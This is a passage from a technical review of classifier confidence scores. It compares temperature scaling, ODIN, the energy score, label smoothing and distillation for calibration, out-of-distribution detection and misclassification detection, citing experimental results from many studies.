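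The results were a large advance in 2017. For a DenseNet (a convolutional network with many connections between layers) trained on CIFAR-10, with patches cropped from TinyImageNet photos as novel inputs, FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3% and AUROC rose from 0.953 to 0.991. For the same design trained on CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 67.8% to 17.3%. FPR95 fell less for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, from 38.9% to 23.4%.

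These figures combine both steps, but another of their experiments makes it possible to separate them. Liang and colleagues chose the settings on one set of novel images and tested them on the others. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, cropped scenes from the LSUN dataset led to T = 1,000 and no perturbation. Cropped TinyImageNet photos led to the same temperature with ε = 0.0014. Comparing the FPR95 under these two settings shows what each step contributed:

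| Novel images | Softmax score, T = 1 | T = 1,000 | T = 1,000 and perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN scenes | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

Temperature accounts for most of the improvement on all five sets. Perturbation roughly halves the remaining errors on three of them but worsens detection on the cropped LSUN scenes. Perturbation can work without a high temperature. For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet with random noise as the novel input, the search gave T = 1, and FPR95 fell from 88.3% to 0.5% on one kind of noise.

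The main results are somewhat optimistic because Liang and colleagues chose the settings using novel images. They set aside 1,000 images from each novel set, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε on them, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95. They then tested on the remaining images from the same set. Real users rarely have samples of the novel inputs they will encounter. *OpenOOD v1.5* criticizes such practices and lists ODIN among the methods that set their parameters with test samples.

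Liang and colleagues argued that the choice of tuning images appeared to matter little, and the table partly supports them, since both settings do far better than the plain softmax score. But all of those novel images came from unrelated datasets or were noise. When they trained a DenseNet on 80 classes of CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as novel inputs, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%, and their search gave T = 1 for this network and two others. A high temperature therefore seems to help much more with inputs that differ plainly from the training data than with new classes of the same kind.

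### Why calibration needs a much lower temperature

At T = 1,000, the softmax score is useless as a probability. If the top logit in a ten-class network exceeds the others by 10 on average, the score is about 0.101, barely above the minimum of 0.1. If the network is right 95% of the time, its ECE is about 0.85. This doesn't hurt detection, which depends only on the order of the scores.

The loss used to fit a calibration temperature rules out such high temperatures. When every class has a probability close to 0.1, the average negative log-likelihood is about log 10, or 2.30. Giving the predicted class 0.95 and splitting the rest equally among the other nine would lower the loss to 0.31. The search therefore stops at a temperature where the scores roughly match the accuracy on familiar images.

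For most networks that temperature is close to 1. Among the working ImageNet models in *STAMP* (2026), the highest fitted temperature was 1.37. The models with temperatures above 3 had classification layers that didn't work, with accuracies of 0.2% or less. The best temperature can also be below 1. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), networks that classify brain scans were underconfident, and the fitted temperature averaged 0.62, which lowered their ECE from about 0.07 to about 0.02. Calibrating networks like these requires lowering the temperature, while ODIN requires raising it.

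### Later tests of ODIN

Later studies often kept the high temperature and dropped or simplified the rest of the method. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) found that perturbation did not improve results further on ImageNet and set ε to zero. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) uses T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0014 without tuning either, because tuning would require labelled novel inputs.

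*Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) tested ODIN on the novel photos chosen to fool classifiers, using several ImageNet networks, temperatures of 100 and 1,000, and five values of ε. ODIN did better than the softmax score, and its best AUROC was 0.82, for a ResNet-152 at T = 100. This is weak evidence of a general advantage, because the photos are unusually hard for the softmax score and the 0.82 is the best of many combinations. The best FPR95, from a different network at T = 1,000 without perturbation, was 77%, so even then the detector accepted more than three quarters of the novel photos.

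### The maximum logit and the energy score

Two other detection scores skip the softmax normalisation. One is the largest logit, usually called the maximum logit. The other, the energy score, combines all the logits:

$$\text{energy score} = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(z_k)$$

A higher value means a more familiar input. (Some papers define energy with the opposite sign.) The energy score is always at least as large as the maximum logit, and exceeds it by at most log K. Both are simple to compute for photos A and B, and for a photo C whose logits are all 7 lower than A's:

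| Photo | Logits | Softmax score, T = 1 | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 8, 8 | 0.787 | 10 | 10.24 |
| B | 10, 9, 0 | 0.731 | 10 | 10.31 |
| C | 3, 1, 1 | 0.787 | 3 | 3.24 |

The logarithm of the softmax score at T = 1 equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. For photo A this is 10 − 10.24 = −0.24, and exp(−0.24) is 0.787. The subtraction removes the overall level of the logits. Photos A and C have the same gaps between their logits, so their softmax scores are equal at every temperature. The maximum logit and the energy score both rank A as far more familiar than C.

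How much this matters depends on the network. If the last layer has no biases and its weight vectors are evenly spread, as in the arrangement Pearce and colleagues described, the logits of every input sum to zero, so there is no separate overall level to lose. The average gap is then exactly K/(K−1) times the maximum logit, so in the limit of high temperature the softmax score ranks inputs in the same order as the maximum logit. Real networks only approximate this arrangement, but it suggests that the softmax score at a very high temperature and the maximum logit often contain much the same information.

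Neither the energy score nor the maximum logit is a probability. An energy score of 10.24 doesn't correspond to any accuracy, so expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't apply to it. Temperature scaling doesn't change how the maximum logit ranks inputs, because it divides all the logits by the same number. A user can therefore report a temperature-scaled softmax score as the probability that an answer is right and use the maximum logit from the same logits to detect novel inputs.

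The scores are still less reliable on novel inputs that resemble the training data. On the ImageNet benchmark in *OODD* (2025), the energy score has an AUROC of 0.895 on far-OOD inputs and 0.759 on near-OOD inputs. The corresponding FPR95 values are 38% and 69%.

### Does the best temperature for novelty also help to find wrong answers?

Raising the temperature can make a score worse at identifying wrong answers on familiar inputs. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this on ten networks trained with the usual loss. The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers fell from 0.841 at T = 1 to 0.789 at T ≈ 15.

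The score doesn't lose all of this information, even at the settings ODIN uses. Liang and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 test images by ODIN score and found that their DenseNet correctly classified up to 98.5% of the top-scoring 80%, but only about 82% of the rest. The ranking was informative even though nearly all of the scores must have been close to 0.1.

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, studied selective prediction with 84 ImageNet classifiers. They used 5,000 images to fit each score's settings and 45,000 to test it, and repeated this for ten random splits. Their measure is a normalised AURC, which is 0 for a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one and 1 for a score that ranks them at random. Two of the networks gave very different results:

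| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, T = 1 | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| Softmax score, T fitted for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Softmax score, T fitted to minimise AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Gap between the top two logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Maximum logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Maximum logit after normalisation | 0.169 | 0.202 |

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the calibration temperature helped, but choosing T directly for selective prediction helped much more. For VGG16, no temperature made a noticeable difference. These two networks are not typical, because Cattelan and Silva picked EfficientNet-V2-XL for its unusually poor confidence ranking and VGG16 as a less accurate network whose softmax score already worked well. Some adjustment of the score brought a considerable gain for 58 of the 84 networks. An earlier study of 523 ImageNet classifiers also found that calibration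 temperatures improved selective prediction for some networks and worsened it for others.

Cattelan and Silva's results suggested that underconfidence causes poor rankings, although they had expected the cause to be overconfidence. An underconfident network can give too much probability to classes whose logits are far below the top one. Suppose the top logit is 10 and the other 999 are all 2. At T = 1, each of the others adds very little to the sum, but together they lower the score to 0.75. At T = 0.5, they add almost nothing, and the score is 0.9999. A low temperature therefore makes the score depend mainly on the top two logits, which is why the third and fourth rows are so similar for EfficientNet-V2-XL.

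Lowering the temperature to find wrong answers is the opposite of ODIN's adjustment, which raises it to find novel inputs. Finding wrong answers depends mainly on whether a second class scores close to the top one, which a low temperature emphasises. The gaps to the remaining classes also help in finding novel inputs, and a high temperature gives those gaps more weight.

The maximum logit often improves the detection of far-OOD inputs, but here it was the worst of the six scores on both networks. A blurred photo with strong features of both a cat and a dog can have a very high top logit even though the two classes are almost equally likely. Cattelan and Silva's normalisation mostly fixes this by subtracting the average logit and dividing by a measure of the logits' size. Because this removes the logits' level and scale, better selective prediction doesn't imply better OOD detection.

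### Calibration and detection after scaling in ultrasound images

In *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured OOD detection with both unscaled and temperature-scaled scores, using the unscaled scores for their main comparison. They concluded that the detection results depended on the choice of score and scaling, and that good calibration on familiar scans did not guarantee good detection.

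They trained ten-class networks on scans of several organs and used scans of other anatomy as novel inputs. One network was simple and used the ordinary training loss. The other had several added components and a loss intended to make it express uncertainty. The figures are averages over ten training runs:

| Novel scans | Network | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | AUROC, unscaled score |
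|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal | Simple | 0.078 | 0.031 | 0.936 |
| Fetal | Complex | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.960 |
| Lung | Simple | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.933 |
| Lung | Complex | 0.057 | 0.013 | 0.920 |

In the experiment with fetal scans, the complex network was better calibrated than the simple one before temperature scaling but worse calibrated afterwards. The complex network had the higher AUROC, so a user who picked the network with the lower ECE after scaling would have got the weaker detector. With lung scans as the novel inputs, the simple network had both the lower ECE and the higher average AUROC, but the complex network's AUROC varied so much between runs that the difference in AUROC may be due to chance.

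Song and colleagues also tested whether a fitted temperature still works on new images of the same classes. They ran the complex networks from the fetal experiment, with their temperatures unchanged, on 648 breast scans from another collection. The ECE was 0.183 without scaling and 0.194 with it, so scaling that improved calibration on the original scans made it slightly worse on new scans of the same organ.

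## Does better calibration bring better detection?

Better calibration doesn't reliably bring better detection. Some training methods lower ECE but make novel inputs or wrong answers harder to detect, while others improve calibration and detection together. ECE can fall when all scores drop by a similar amount, but detection improves only if the order of the scores improves. The same change can also affect misclassification detection and OOD detection differently.

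### Label smoothing and novel inputs

Label smoothing is a training method that discourages very high scores. Normally the training target for a dog photo is 1 for "dog" and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing takes a share α of the target from the true class and divides it equally among all K classes:

$$\text{target for the true class} = 1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{K}, \qquad \text{target for each other class} = \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

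With three classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing sets the targets for a dog photo to 0.933 for "dog" and 0.033 each for "cat" and "horse". Under ordinary targets, a network can always lower its loss on this photo by widening the gap between the "dog" logit and the others. Under the smoothed targets, the loss is lowest at a gap of 3.33, where the score is 0.933, and a wider gap raises the loss. Smoothing reduces overconfidence, but too much of it makes the network underconfident. At α = 0.3, the target for "dog" is only 0.8, which is too low for a network that is right 95% of the time.

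Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how smoothing affects calibration and OOD detection. They trained a Wide ResNet on house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different smoothing strengths (α), and used other image datasets as novel inputs. ECE was lowest at a moderate α and rose beyond it. The AUROC for novel inputs fell at every strength they tested, and fell further as α increased, so moderate smoothing improved calibration but made OOD detection worse. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the AUROC dropped sharply once the ECE began to rise, so strong smoothing harmed both.

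Vaze and colleagues had included label smoothing in a training recipe that greatly improved the detection of novel classes. But the recipe also included longer training and stronger augmentation, which may have outweighed any harm from the smoothing. They also tested detection on held-out classes from the same dataset, whereas Lee and Cheon tested it on inputs from other datasets. Lee and Cheon's experiment is better evidence about the effect of label smoothing alone, although it covers only one network design.

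Lee and Cheon explained the harm by comparing label smoothing with outlier exposure, which trains the network on examples of novel inputs as well as familiar ones. For the novel examples, the network is trained to give every class the same probability. Label smoothing mixes some of this uniform target into the labels of familiar images, so it trains the network to treat them partly as if they were novel.

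This explanation is incomplete, because AUROC would not change if smoothing lowered the scores of familiar and novel inputs without changing their order. Smoothing must lower the scores of familiar inputs more than those of novel ones. This is plausible because the loss acts directly only on training images and does not require the scores of novel images to fall by as much.

### Label smoothing and wrong answers

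Label smoothing also makes it harder to find a network's wrong answers on familiar inputs. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label the pixels of street scenes. They changed only the smoothing strength, α, between training runs. Compared with ordinary networks, the smoothed networks made slightly fewer errors when they answered nearly everything, but more errors when they answered only the highest-scoring inputs. To keep errors on ImageNet to at most 1%, every smoothed network had to reject almost all the images.

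Smoothing would not change the order of the scores if the network learned the smoothed targets perfectly. An answer with probability q of being right would score (1 − α)q + α/K, which rises with q. But real networks fit some inputs better than others, and Xia and colleagues used the gradient of the loss to show why this affects the ranking.

Write $p_k$ for the network's probability for class k and $q_k$ for the true probability. The gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to logit $z_k$ is $p_k - q_k$. Label smoothing replaces $q_k$ with $(1-\alpha)q_k + \alpha/K$, which changes the gradient by

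$$\left(p_k - (1-\alpha)q_k - \frac{\alpha}{K}\right) - \left(p_k - q_k\right) = \alpha q_k - \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Training moves each logit opposite to its gradient, so the term $\alpha q_k$ pushes the logit down. The term $\alpha/K$ pushes all the logits up equally, which does not change the softmax.

Suppose two photos both score 0.9 for "cat", but the true probability of a cat is 0.95 for the first and only 0.40 for the second, which the network has fitted badly. With α = 0.1, label smoothing adds a downward push of 0.095 to the first photo's "cat" logit and 0.040 to the second's, so it reduces confidence more in the answer that is likely to be right. The push is proportional to α, which fits the finding that stronger smoothing does more harm.

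If this explanation is correct, among answers with the same softmax score, the wrong ones should tend to have higher maximum logits. Xia and colleagues found this pattern in a smoothed ResNet-50 on images outside its training set, but not in an ordinary ResNet-50. This supports the explanation well, although the gradients describe individual training steps, not the finished network.

They also mixed 40,000 ImageNet photos with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, which the networks fit less well, and accepted the 10% of images with the highest scores:

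| Training | Wrong answers among the 9,088 accepted | Error rate, accepted photos | Error rate, accepted sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 168 (1.8%) | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| α = 0.1 | 470 (5.2%) | 2.3% | 17.8% |
| α = 0.2 | 774 (8.5%) | 3.3% | 24.1% |
| α = 0.3 | 905 (10.0%) | 3.8% | 27.4% |

The number of accepted sketches also doubled, from 1,148 with ordinary training to 2,362 at α = 0.3. Sketches of trained classes are a case of covariate shift, so this isn't a test of OOD detection. But if smoothing leaves the scores of badly fitted inputs relatively high, it may do the same for novel inputs, which would help explain Lee and Cheon's result.

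Normalising the logits, as Cattelan and Silva did, repairs most of the damage that label smoothing does to selective prediction. When two answers have the same softmax score, normalisation gives less confidence to the one with the higher maximum logit, which in smoothed networks is more often wrong. It made little difference to networks with ordinary training. Xia and colleagues noticed that many of the accurate ImageNet classifiers whose confidence scores ranked their answers poorly in earlier studies had been trained with label smoothing. This may partly explain why normalisation helped so many of Cattelan and Silva's networks.

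### Other calibration methods and OOD detectors

Like label smoothing, some other calibration methods make wrong answers harder to find. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested several calibration methods on misclassification detection in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*. A follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), added methods for OOD detection. It covered a ResNet, a Wide ResNet and a DenseNet, each trained three times on CIFAR-10 and three times on CIFAR-100.

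Besides label smoothing, the calibration methods in the follow-up included three that change training:

- Mixup trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportions.
- Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently.
- An $L_p$ penalty discourages large logits.

Of the OOD methods, LogitNorm and outlier exposure also change training, while the other four only compute a different score from a trained network. The table gives the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers on familiar images. The last column is the average over all three networks and both datasets:

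| Method | Designed for | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score, ordinary training | – | 0.901 | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Focal loss | Calibration | 0.907 | 0.846 | 0.890 |
| Mixup | Calibration | 0.862 | 0.846 | 0.875 |
| $L_p$ penalty | Calibration | 0.882 | 0.821 | 0.869 |
| Label smoothing | Calibration | 0.814 | 0.824 | 0.837 |
| Outlier exposure | OOD detection | 0.900 | 0.838 | 0.882 |
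| LogitNorm | OOD detection | 0.888 | 0.796 | 0.848 |
| Maximum logit | OOD detection | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.846 |
| Energy score | OOD detection | 0.847 | 0.768 | 0.840 |
| ReAct | OOD detection | 0.799 | 0.749 | 0.817 |
| ODIN | OOD detection | 0.795 | 0.690 | 0.770 |

Ten methods, each tested on six combinations of network and dataset, had a lower AUROC than the ordinary softmax score in 59 of 60 comparisons. The exception was focal loss with the ResNet on CIFAR-10. Some of the differences are too small to matter, especially for focal loss and outlier exposure, but label smoothing lowered the AUROC by almost 0.06 on average and ODIN by more than 0.12. ResNets trained on ImageNet showed a similar pattern.

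The methods did improve calibration. Focal loss reduced the ECE of the ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 15.0% to 5.7%, but its AUROC for detecting wrong answers barely changed. In the 2023 study, mixup reduced the ECE of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 4.1% to 3.0%, while the AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.869. A large improvement in calibration can therefore leave misclassification detection almost unchanged, and detection can get clearly worse even when calibration improves.

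Zhu and colleagues argue that these methods improve calibration by lowering scores for all images, which erases information about which images are hard. Correct predictions become underconfident, and their scores overlap more with those of wrong predictions. Calibration doesn't prevent this overlap, because a calibrated score can still lack refinement.

They also found that mixup and label smoothing lowered the overall ECE but raised the ECE of the right answers alone. This increase is weaker evidence than the greater overlap between the scores of right and wrong answers. Accuracy among right answers is always 100%, so their ECE is the gap between their average score and 1. Any method that corrects overconfidence by lowering all the scores will widen that gap, even if it doesn't change the order of the scores.

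### Why OOD detectors can miss wrong answers

The ideal rule for rejecting wrong answers differs from the ideal rule for rejecting novel inputs. Zhu and colleagues used this difference to explain why OOD detectors did badly at detecting misclassifications. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, which is less than 1. The best rule for familiar inputs is to reject an answer if its true probability of being right is below 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8.

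The best rule for novel inputs depends on how common an input is among familiar and novel inputs. It rejects input x if

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{ID})}{p(x \mid \text{OOD})} < \frac{\text{share of OOD inputs}}{\text{share of ID inputs}}$$

In a simple example, a single measurement describes each animal. Cats follow a bell curve centred on −2, dogs follow one centred on 2, both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the two animals are equally common. An animal at 0 is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, so the first rule rejects it if c is less than 0.5. At 6, an animal that is either a cat or a dog is almost certainly a dog, so the first rule accepts it. But dogs rarely measure 6, so the second rule rejects the input if novel inputs are more common there.

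A detector that looks for rare inputs therefore gives a low score to an unusual dog that the network classifies correctly, and may give a higher score to an animal nearer the middle that the network misclassifies. Novel inputs that fall between the two classes get low scores under both rules, which is why Zhu and colleagues consider the softmax score a reasonable baseline for both tasks.

This explains the general pattern, but ODIN, the energy score and the maximum logit don't measure density directly. A simpler reason is that the maximum logit and the energy score can also be high when two classes are nearly tied.

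Switching to these scores can also affect the two detection tasks differently without changing calibration. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that the detectors they tested worked for OOD detection. Replacing the softmax score with the maximum logit doesn't change the network, its answers or the ECE of its softmax scores, but it made wrong answers harder to detect in all six comparisons.

### Can recalibration help to find wrong answers?

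Studies have reached different conclusions about whether temperature scaling helps misclassification detection. Zhu and colleagues found that fitting the temperature on validation images lowered the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.018 for all three networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Even when they fitted the temperature on the test images, the AUROC rose by at most about 0.002.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, found that temperature scaling improved both selective prediction and the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers in most of 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. In some cases it worsened the ECE, which it is meant to reduce.

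The two results may differ because calibration moved the temperature in opposite directions. Networks trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR tend to be overconfident, so calibrating them requires a higher temperature, which tends to make wrong answers harder to find. Many ImageNet classifiers were trained with label smoothing and may be underconfident and so need a lower temperature, which can make wrong answers easier to find. Testing this explanation would require comparing the gains with each network's fitted temperature.

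Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, argue that calibration can help if it corrects underconfidence as well as overconfidence. A single temperature can't do this when a network is overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others. Their method starts with the usual fitted temperature T and adjusts it for each class:

$$T_k = T\,(1 + \gamma\, m_k)$$

Here $m_k$ is based on the average confidence minus accuracy for class k, rescaled to make the classes comparable. It is positive for an overconfident class and negative for an underconfident one. The number γ controls the size of the adjustment. With T = 1.5 and γ = 0.2, a class with $m_k$ = 0.5 gets a temperature of 1.65, and one with $m_k$ = −0.5 gets 1.35.

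On Tiny ImageNet, this reduced the ECE of a ResNet-50 from 3.8% to 1.1%, compared with 1.4% for ordinary temperature scaling. Ao and colleagues then removed the test images with the most uncertain predictions, as if referring them to an expert, and measured accuracy on the rest. Of the calibration methods they compared, only their own and ordinary temperature scaling did better than the uncalibrated network. Their own had the larger advantage, particularly when they removed 15% to 40% of the images. The label-smoothed network started with the highest accuracy but fell behind after they removed 5%.

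They also calibrated several ImageNet classifiers. Before calibration, a Swin Transformer had the highest accuracy on all the images, but a Vision Transformer overtook it once they removed 15% of them. After calibration, the Swin Transformer stayed ahead until they removed 30%. The Swin Transformer had been strongly underconfident, so this fits the idea that correcting underconfidence can improve the ranking.

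These results don't contradict the finding that many calibration methods harm detection. Zhu and colleagues themselves wrote in 2023 that a lower ECE need not mean worse misclassification detection, and they developed a training method that improved both. Ao and colleagues show a benefit for some networks, but they present it as accuracy curves and rank the images by entropy instead of the softmax score. Using a separate temperature for each class can also change which class has the largest logit, though accuracy in the Tiny ImageNet experiment only went from 64.8% to 64.9%.

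### Patterns across 523 ImageNet classifiers

The classifiers whose confidence best separates right answers from wrong ones are sometimes also the best calibrated. In the comparison by Galil and colleagues, a group of Vision Transformers did better than all other models on both ECE and the AUROC for detecting wrong answers. Only some ways of training Vision Transformers produced this result, so the architecture alone doesn't explain it.

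Accuracy was a poor predictor of how well a classifier ranks its answers. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, a smaller Vision Transformer, but its accuracy never exceeded 95%, no matter how many low-scoring images it rejected. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% whenever it classified fewer than half of the images.

Within a family of models, calibration and misclassification detection can move in opposite directions. In the DLA family, larger and more accurate models had a worse ECE but a better AUROC. In the XCiT family, the larger models had a better ECE but a worse AUROC. A user who picked the best-calibrated model in either family could therefore get a poorer detector of wrong answers.

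All these measurements used images of the trained classes. Galil and colleagues studied novel classes in a 2023 companion paper and found that Vision Transformers were strong OOD detectors too. But calibration and detection can also conflict on novel inputs, as they did with the fetal scans in Song and colleagues' ultrasound comparison.

### Why distillation can improve both

Knowledge distillation is the clearest example of a training method that can improve calibration and the detection of both wrong answers and novel classes. It trains a "student" network partly on the class probabilities that a "teacher" network outputs for each training image. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of ImageNet classifiers that had the same architecture and differed in only one training method. Distillation improved both ECE and the AUROC for wrong answers more than adversarial training or pretraining on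 a larger dataset did. In a companion paper, they found that it also improved the detection of novel classes.

Lee and Cheon fine-tuned a network with outlier exposure, using TinyImageNet photos as the examples of novel inputs. This improved OOD detection but worsened calibration on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, the ECE rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. A student network trained on this network's probabilities had an ECE of 10.6%, lower than the first network's ECE before outlier exposure.

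The student also kept its teacher's ability to detect novel inputs. In one comparison, its AUROC ranged from 0.91 on MNIST digits to almost 1.00 on LSUN scenes, while the teacher's ranged from 0.84 to almost 1.00 on the same sets. The student never trained on novel images, but its training targets came from the teacher, which had. The teacher's training images included some from TinyImageNet, so the near-perfect result on that dataset is less impressive.

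The methods therefore affect the three properties differently:

| Change | Calibration on familiar inputs | Misclassification detection | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate label smoothing | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Temperature scaling | Usually better | Worse on CIFAR, usually better on ImageNet | Better or worse |
| Outlier exposure | Worse in Lee and Cheon's tests | Slightly worse | Better |
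| Maximum logit instead of softmax score | Softmax ECE unchanged | Worse in most tests | Often better on far-OOD inputs |
| Distillation | Usually better | Usually better | Better with a suitable teacher |

Label smoothing and distillation both train on softened targets, so softening alone can't explain why the first harms detection and the second helps. The difference is probably that a teacher's targets vary from image to image. A teacher might give a clear photo of a dog 0.98 for "dog", and a blurred one 0.60 for "dog" and 0.35 for "cat". Label smoothing with α = 0.1 gives both photos a target of 0.933 for "dog". A student trained on the teacher's targets learns that the second photo is harder, which helps it rank its answers as well as score them.

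But this doesn't fully explain the benefit. Galil and colleagues found that distillation greatly improved ECE and the AUROC for detecting wrong answers even when the teacher was much worse than the student on both measures. They also found that smaller, pruned versions of a network could outperform the original network that taught them, which suggests that something in distillation itself also helps.

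## Why are calibration and detection evaluated together, and how should they be?

A deployed classifier receives familiar and novel inputs mixed together, with nothing to mark which is which. The user has to decide whether to trust each answer, which can be wrong because the network misclassified a familiar input or because the input belongs to none of the trained classes. *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, by Li and colleagues, gives the example of a fire detector, which can miss a real fire or raise an alarm over steam.

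Separate tests can also rank networks differently. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way and another with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting MNIST digits as novel, but its softmax score was worse at finding its own wrong answers on CIFAR-100. These results alone don't settle which network to deploy, but the ordinary network did better when the researchers counted both kinds of error in one test.

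### Does calibration survive a change in the data?

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed to be the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods on changed data. They tuned each method on familiar data, then tested it on familiar, altered and novel inputs. The methods included temperature scaling, ensembles of ten separately trained networks, and dropout, which averages many predictions made with random parts of the network switched off.

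They distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test photos in 16 ways at five strengths. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on clean and mildly distorted photos, but the ECE rose significantly as the distortion got stronger. The scaled network was still better calibrated than the unscaled one, though ensembles and dropout tended to do better than both. When they replaced some of the features in online advertising data with random values, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no scaling.

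A fitted temperature can fail in this way because it corrects the gap between confidence and accuracy on one set of data. If fog reduces accuracy from 90% to 60% but the average score only from 0.90 to 0.80, a temperature fitted on clear photos leaves the network overconfident.

Novel inputs have no correct label, so Ovadia and colleagues plotted the distributions of scores and entropies for them instead of computing an ECE. Most methods gave high scores to printed letters when the network was trained only on digits. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of all the methods. This doesn't necessarily mean it detects novel inputs better, because a higher temperature also raises the entropy of familiar inputs.

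Ovadia and colleagues came closest to a joint test. They mixed newsgroup posts with an equal number of texts from an unrelated collection, kept only the inputs that scored above a threshold, and measured accuracy on those. The ordinary network classified 95.5% of the familiar posts correctly, so its accuracy on the whole mixture is about 48% if every answer to a novel text counts as wrong. Raising the threshold should increase accuracy as novel texts and wrong answers drop out. Ensembles did best on this test. An underconfident network can also have high accuracy at a given threshold because only a few easy inputs score above it, so Ovadia and colleagues also plotted the number of remaining inputs.

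### What calibration means on a mixed stream

As noted earlier, calibration can be defined on a mixed stream by counting every answer to a novel input as wrong. Write a(s) for the accuracy on familiar inputs with score s. The accuracy on the whole stream at that score is

$$P(\text{right} \mid s) = a(s)\,\bigl(1 - P(\text{novel} \mid s)\bigr)$$

In the example with 100 familiar and 100 novel inputs, the novel inputs lower the accuracy to 56% at the relabelled score of 0.70 and to 8% at 0.40.

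The formula also gives the calibration error on the mixture. If the scores are calibrated on familiar inputs, then a(s) = s, and the gap between score and accuracy is s × P(novel | s). Write π for the share of novel inputs in the stream. Averaging the gap over all inputs, with one bin per score, gives

$$\text{ECE on the stream} = \pi \times \text{average score of the novel inputs}$$

The novel inputs in the example have an average score of 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.46. With π = 0.5, the ECE on the stream is 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.23, although it is zero on familiar inputs. A softmax score can't fall below 1/K, so a softmax classifier that is calibrated on familiar inputs has an ECE of at least π/K on the stream.

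The average score of novel inputs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel reported alongside the AUROC, is therefore useful because it determines how much these inputs increase the calibration error of an otherwise calibrated network. It doesn't predict how well the score detects them.

### Why most low-scoring inputs can still be familiar

A low score is weak evidence of novelty if novel inputs are rare. Write $f_{\text{ID}}(s)$ for the share of familiar inputs with score s and $f_{\text{OOD}}(s)$ for the share of novel inputs with that score. Bayes' rule gives

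$$P(\text{novel} \mid s) = \frac{\pi\, f_{\text{OOD}}(s)}{\pi\, f_{\text{OOD}}(s) + (1-\pi)\, f_{\text{ID}}(s)}$$

In the example, 80% of novel inputs and 20% of familiar inputs get the lower score. If 1% of the stream is novel, the probability that a low-scoring input is novel is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.198), or about 4%. The table shows how the results change with the share of novel inputs:

| Novel inputs in the stream | Novel among low-scoring inputs | Accuracy at score 0.70 | Accuracy at score 0.40 | ECE on the stream | AUROC |
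|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% | 38% | 0.005 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 31% | 68% | 28% | 0.046 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 80% | 56% | 8% | 0.230 | 0.80 |

AUROC does not depend on how rare novel inputs are. A detector can therefore score 0.80 both on a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and novel inputs and on a real stream where novel inputs are so rare that nearly every alarm is false.

These false alarms are less of a problem if the user only wants to avoid wrong answers. Of 10,000 inputs with 1% novel, 2,060 get the lower score. Of these, 80 are novel and 1,188 are familiar inputs that the network misclassifies, so rejecting all 2,060 prevents 1,268 wrong answers but also discards 792 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a rejection. But the same 2,060 inputs would be a poor selection for a user who wants to collect examples of new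 classes, because only 80 of them are novel.

### One test for every kind of failure

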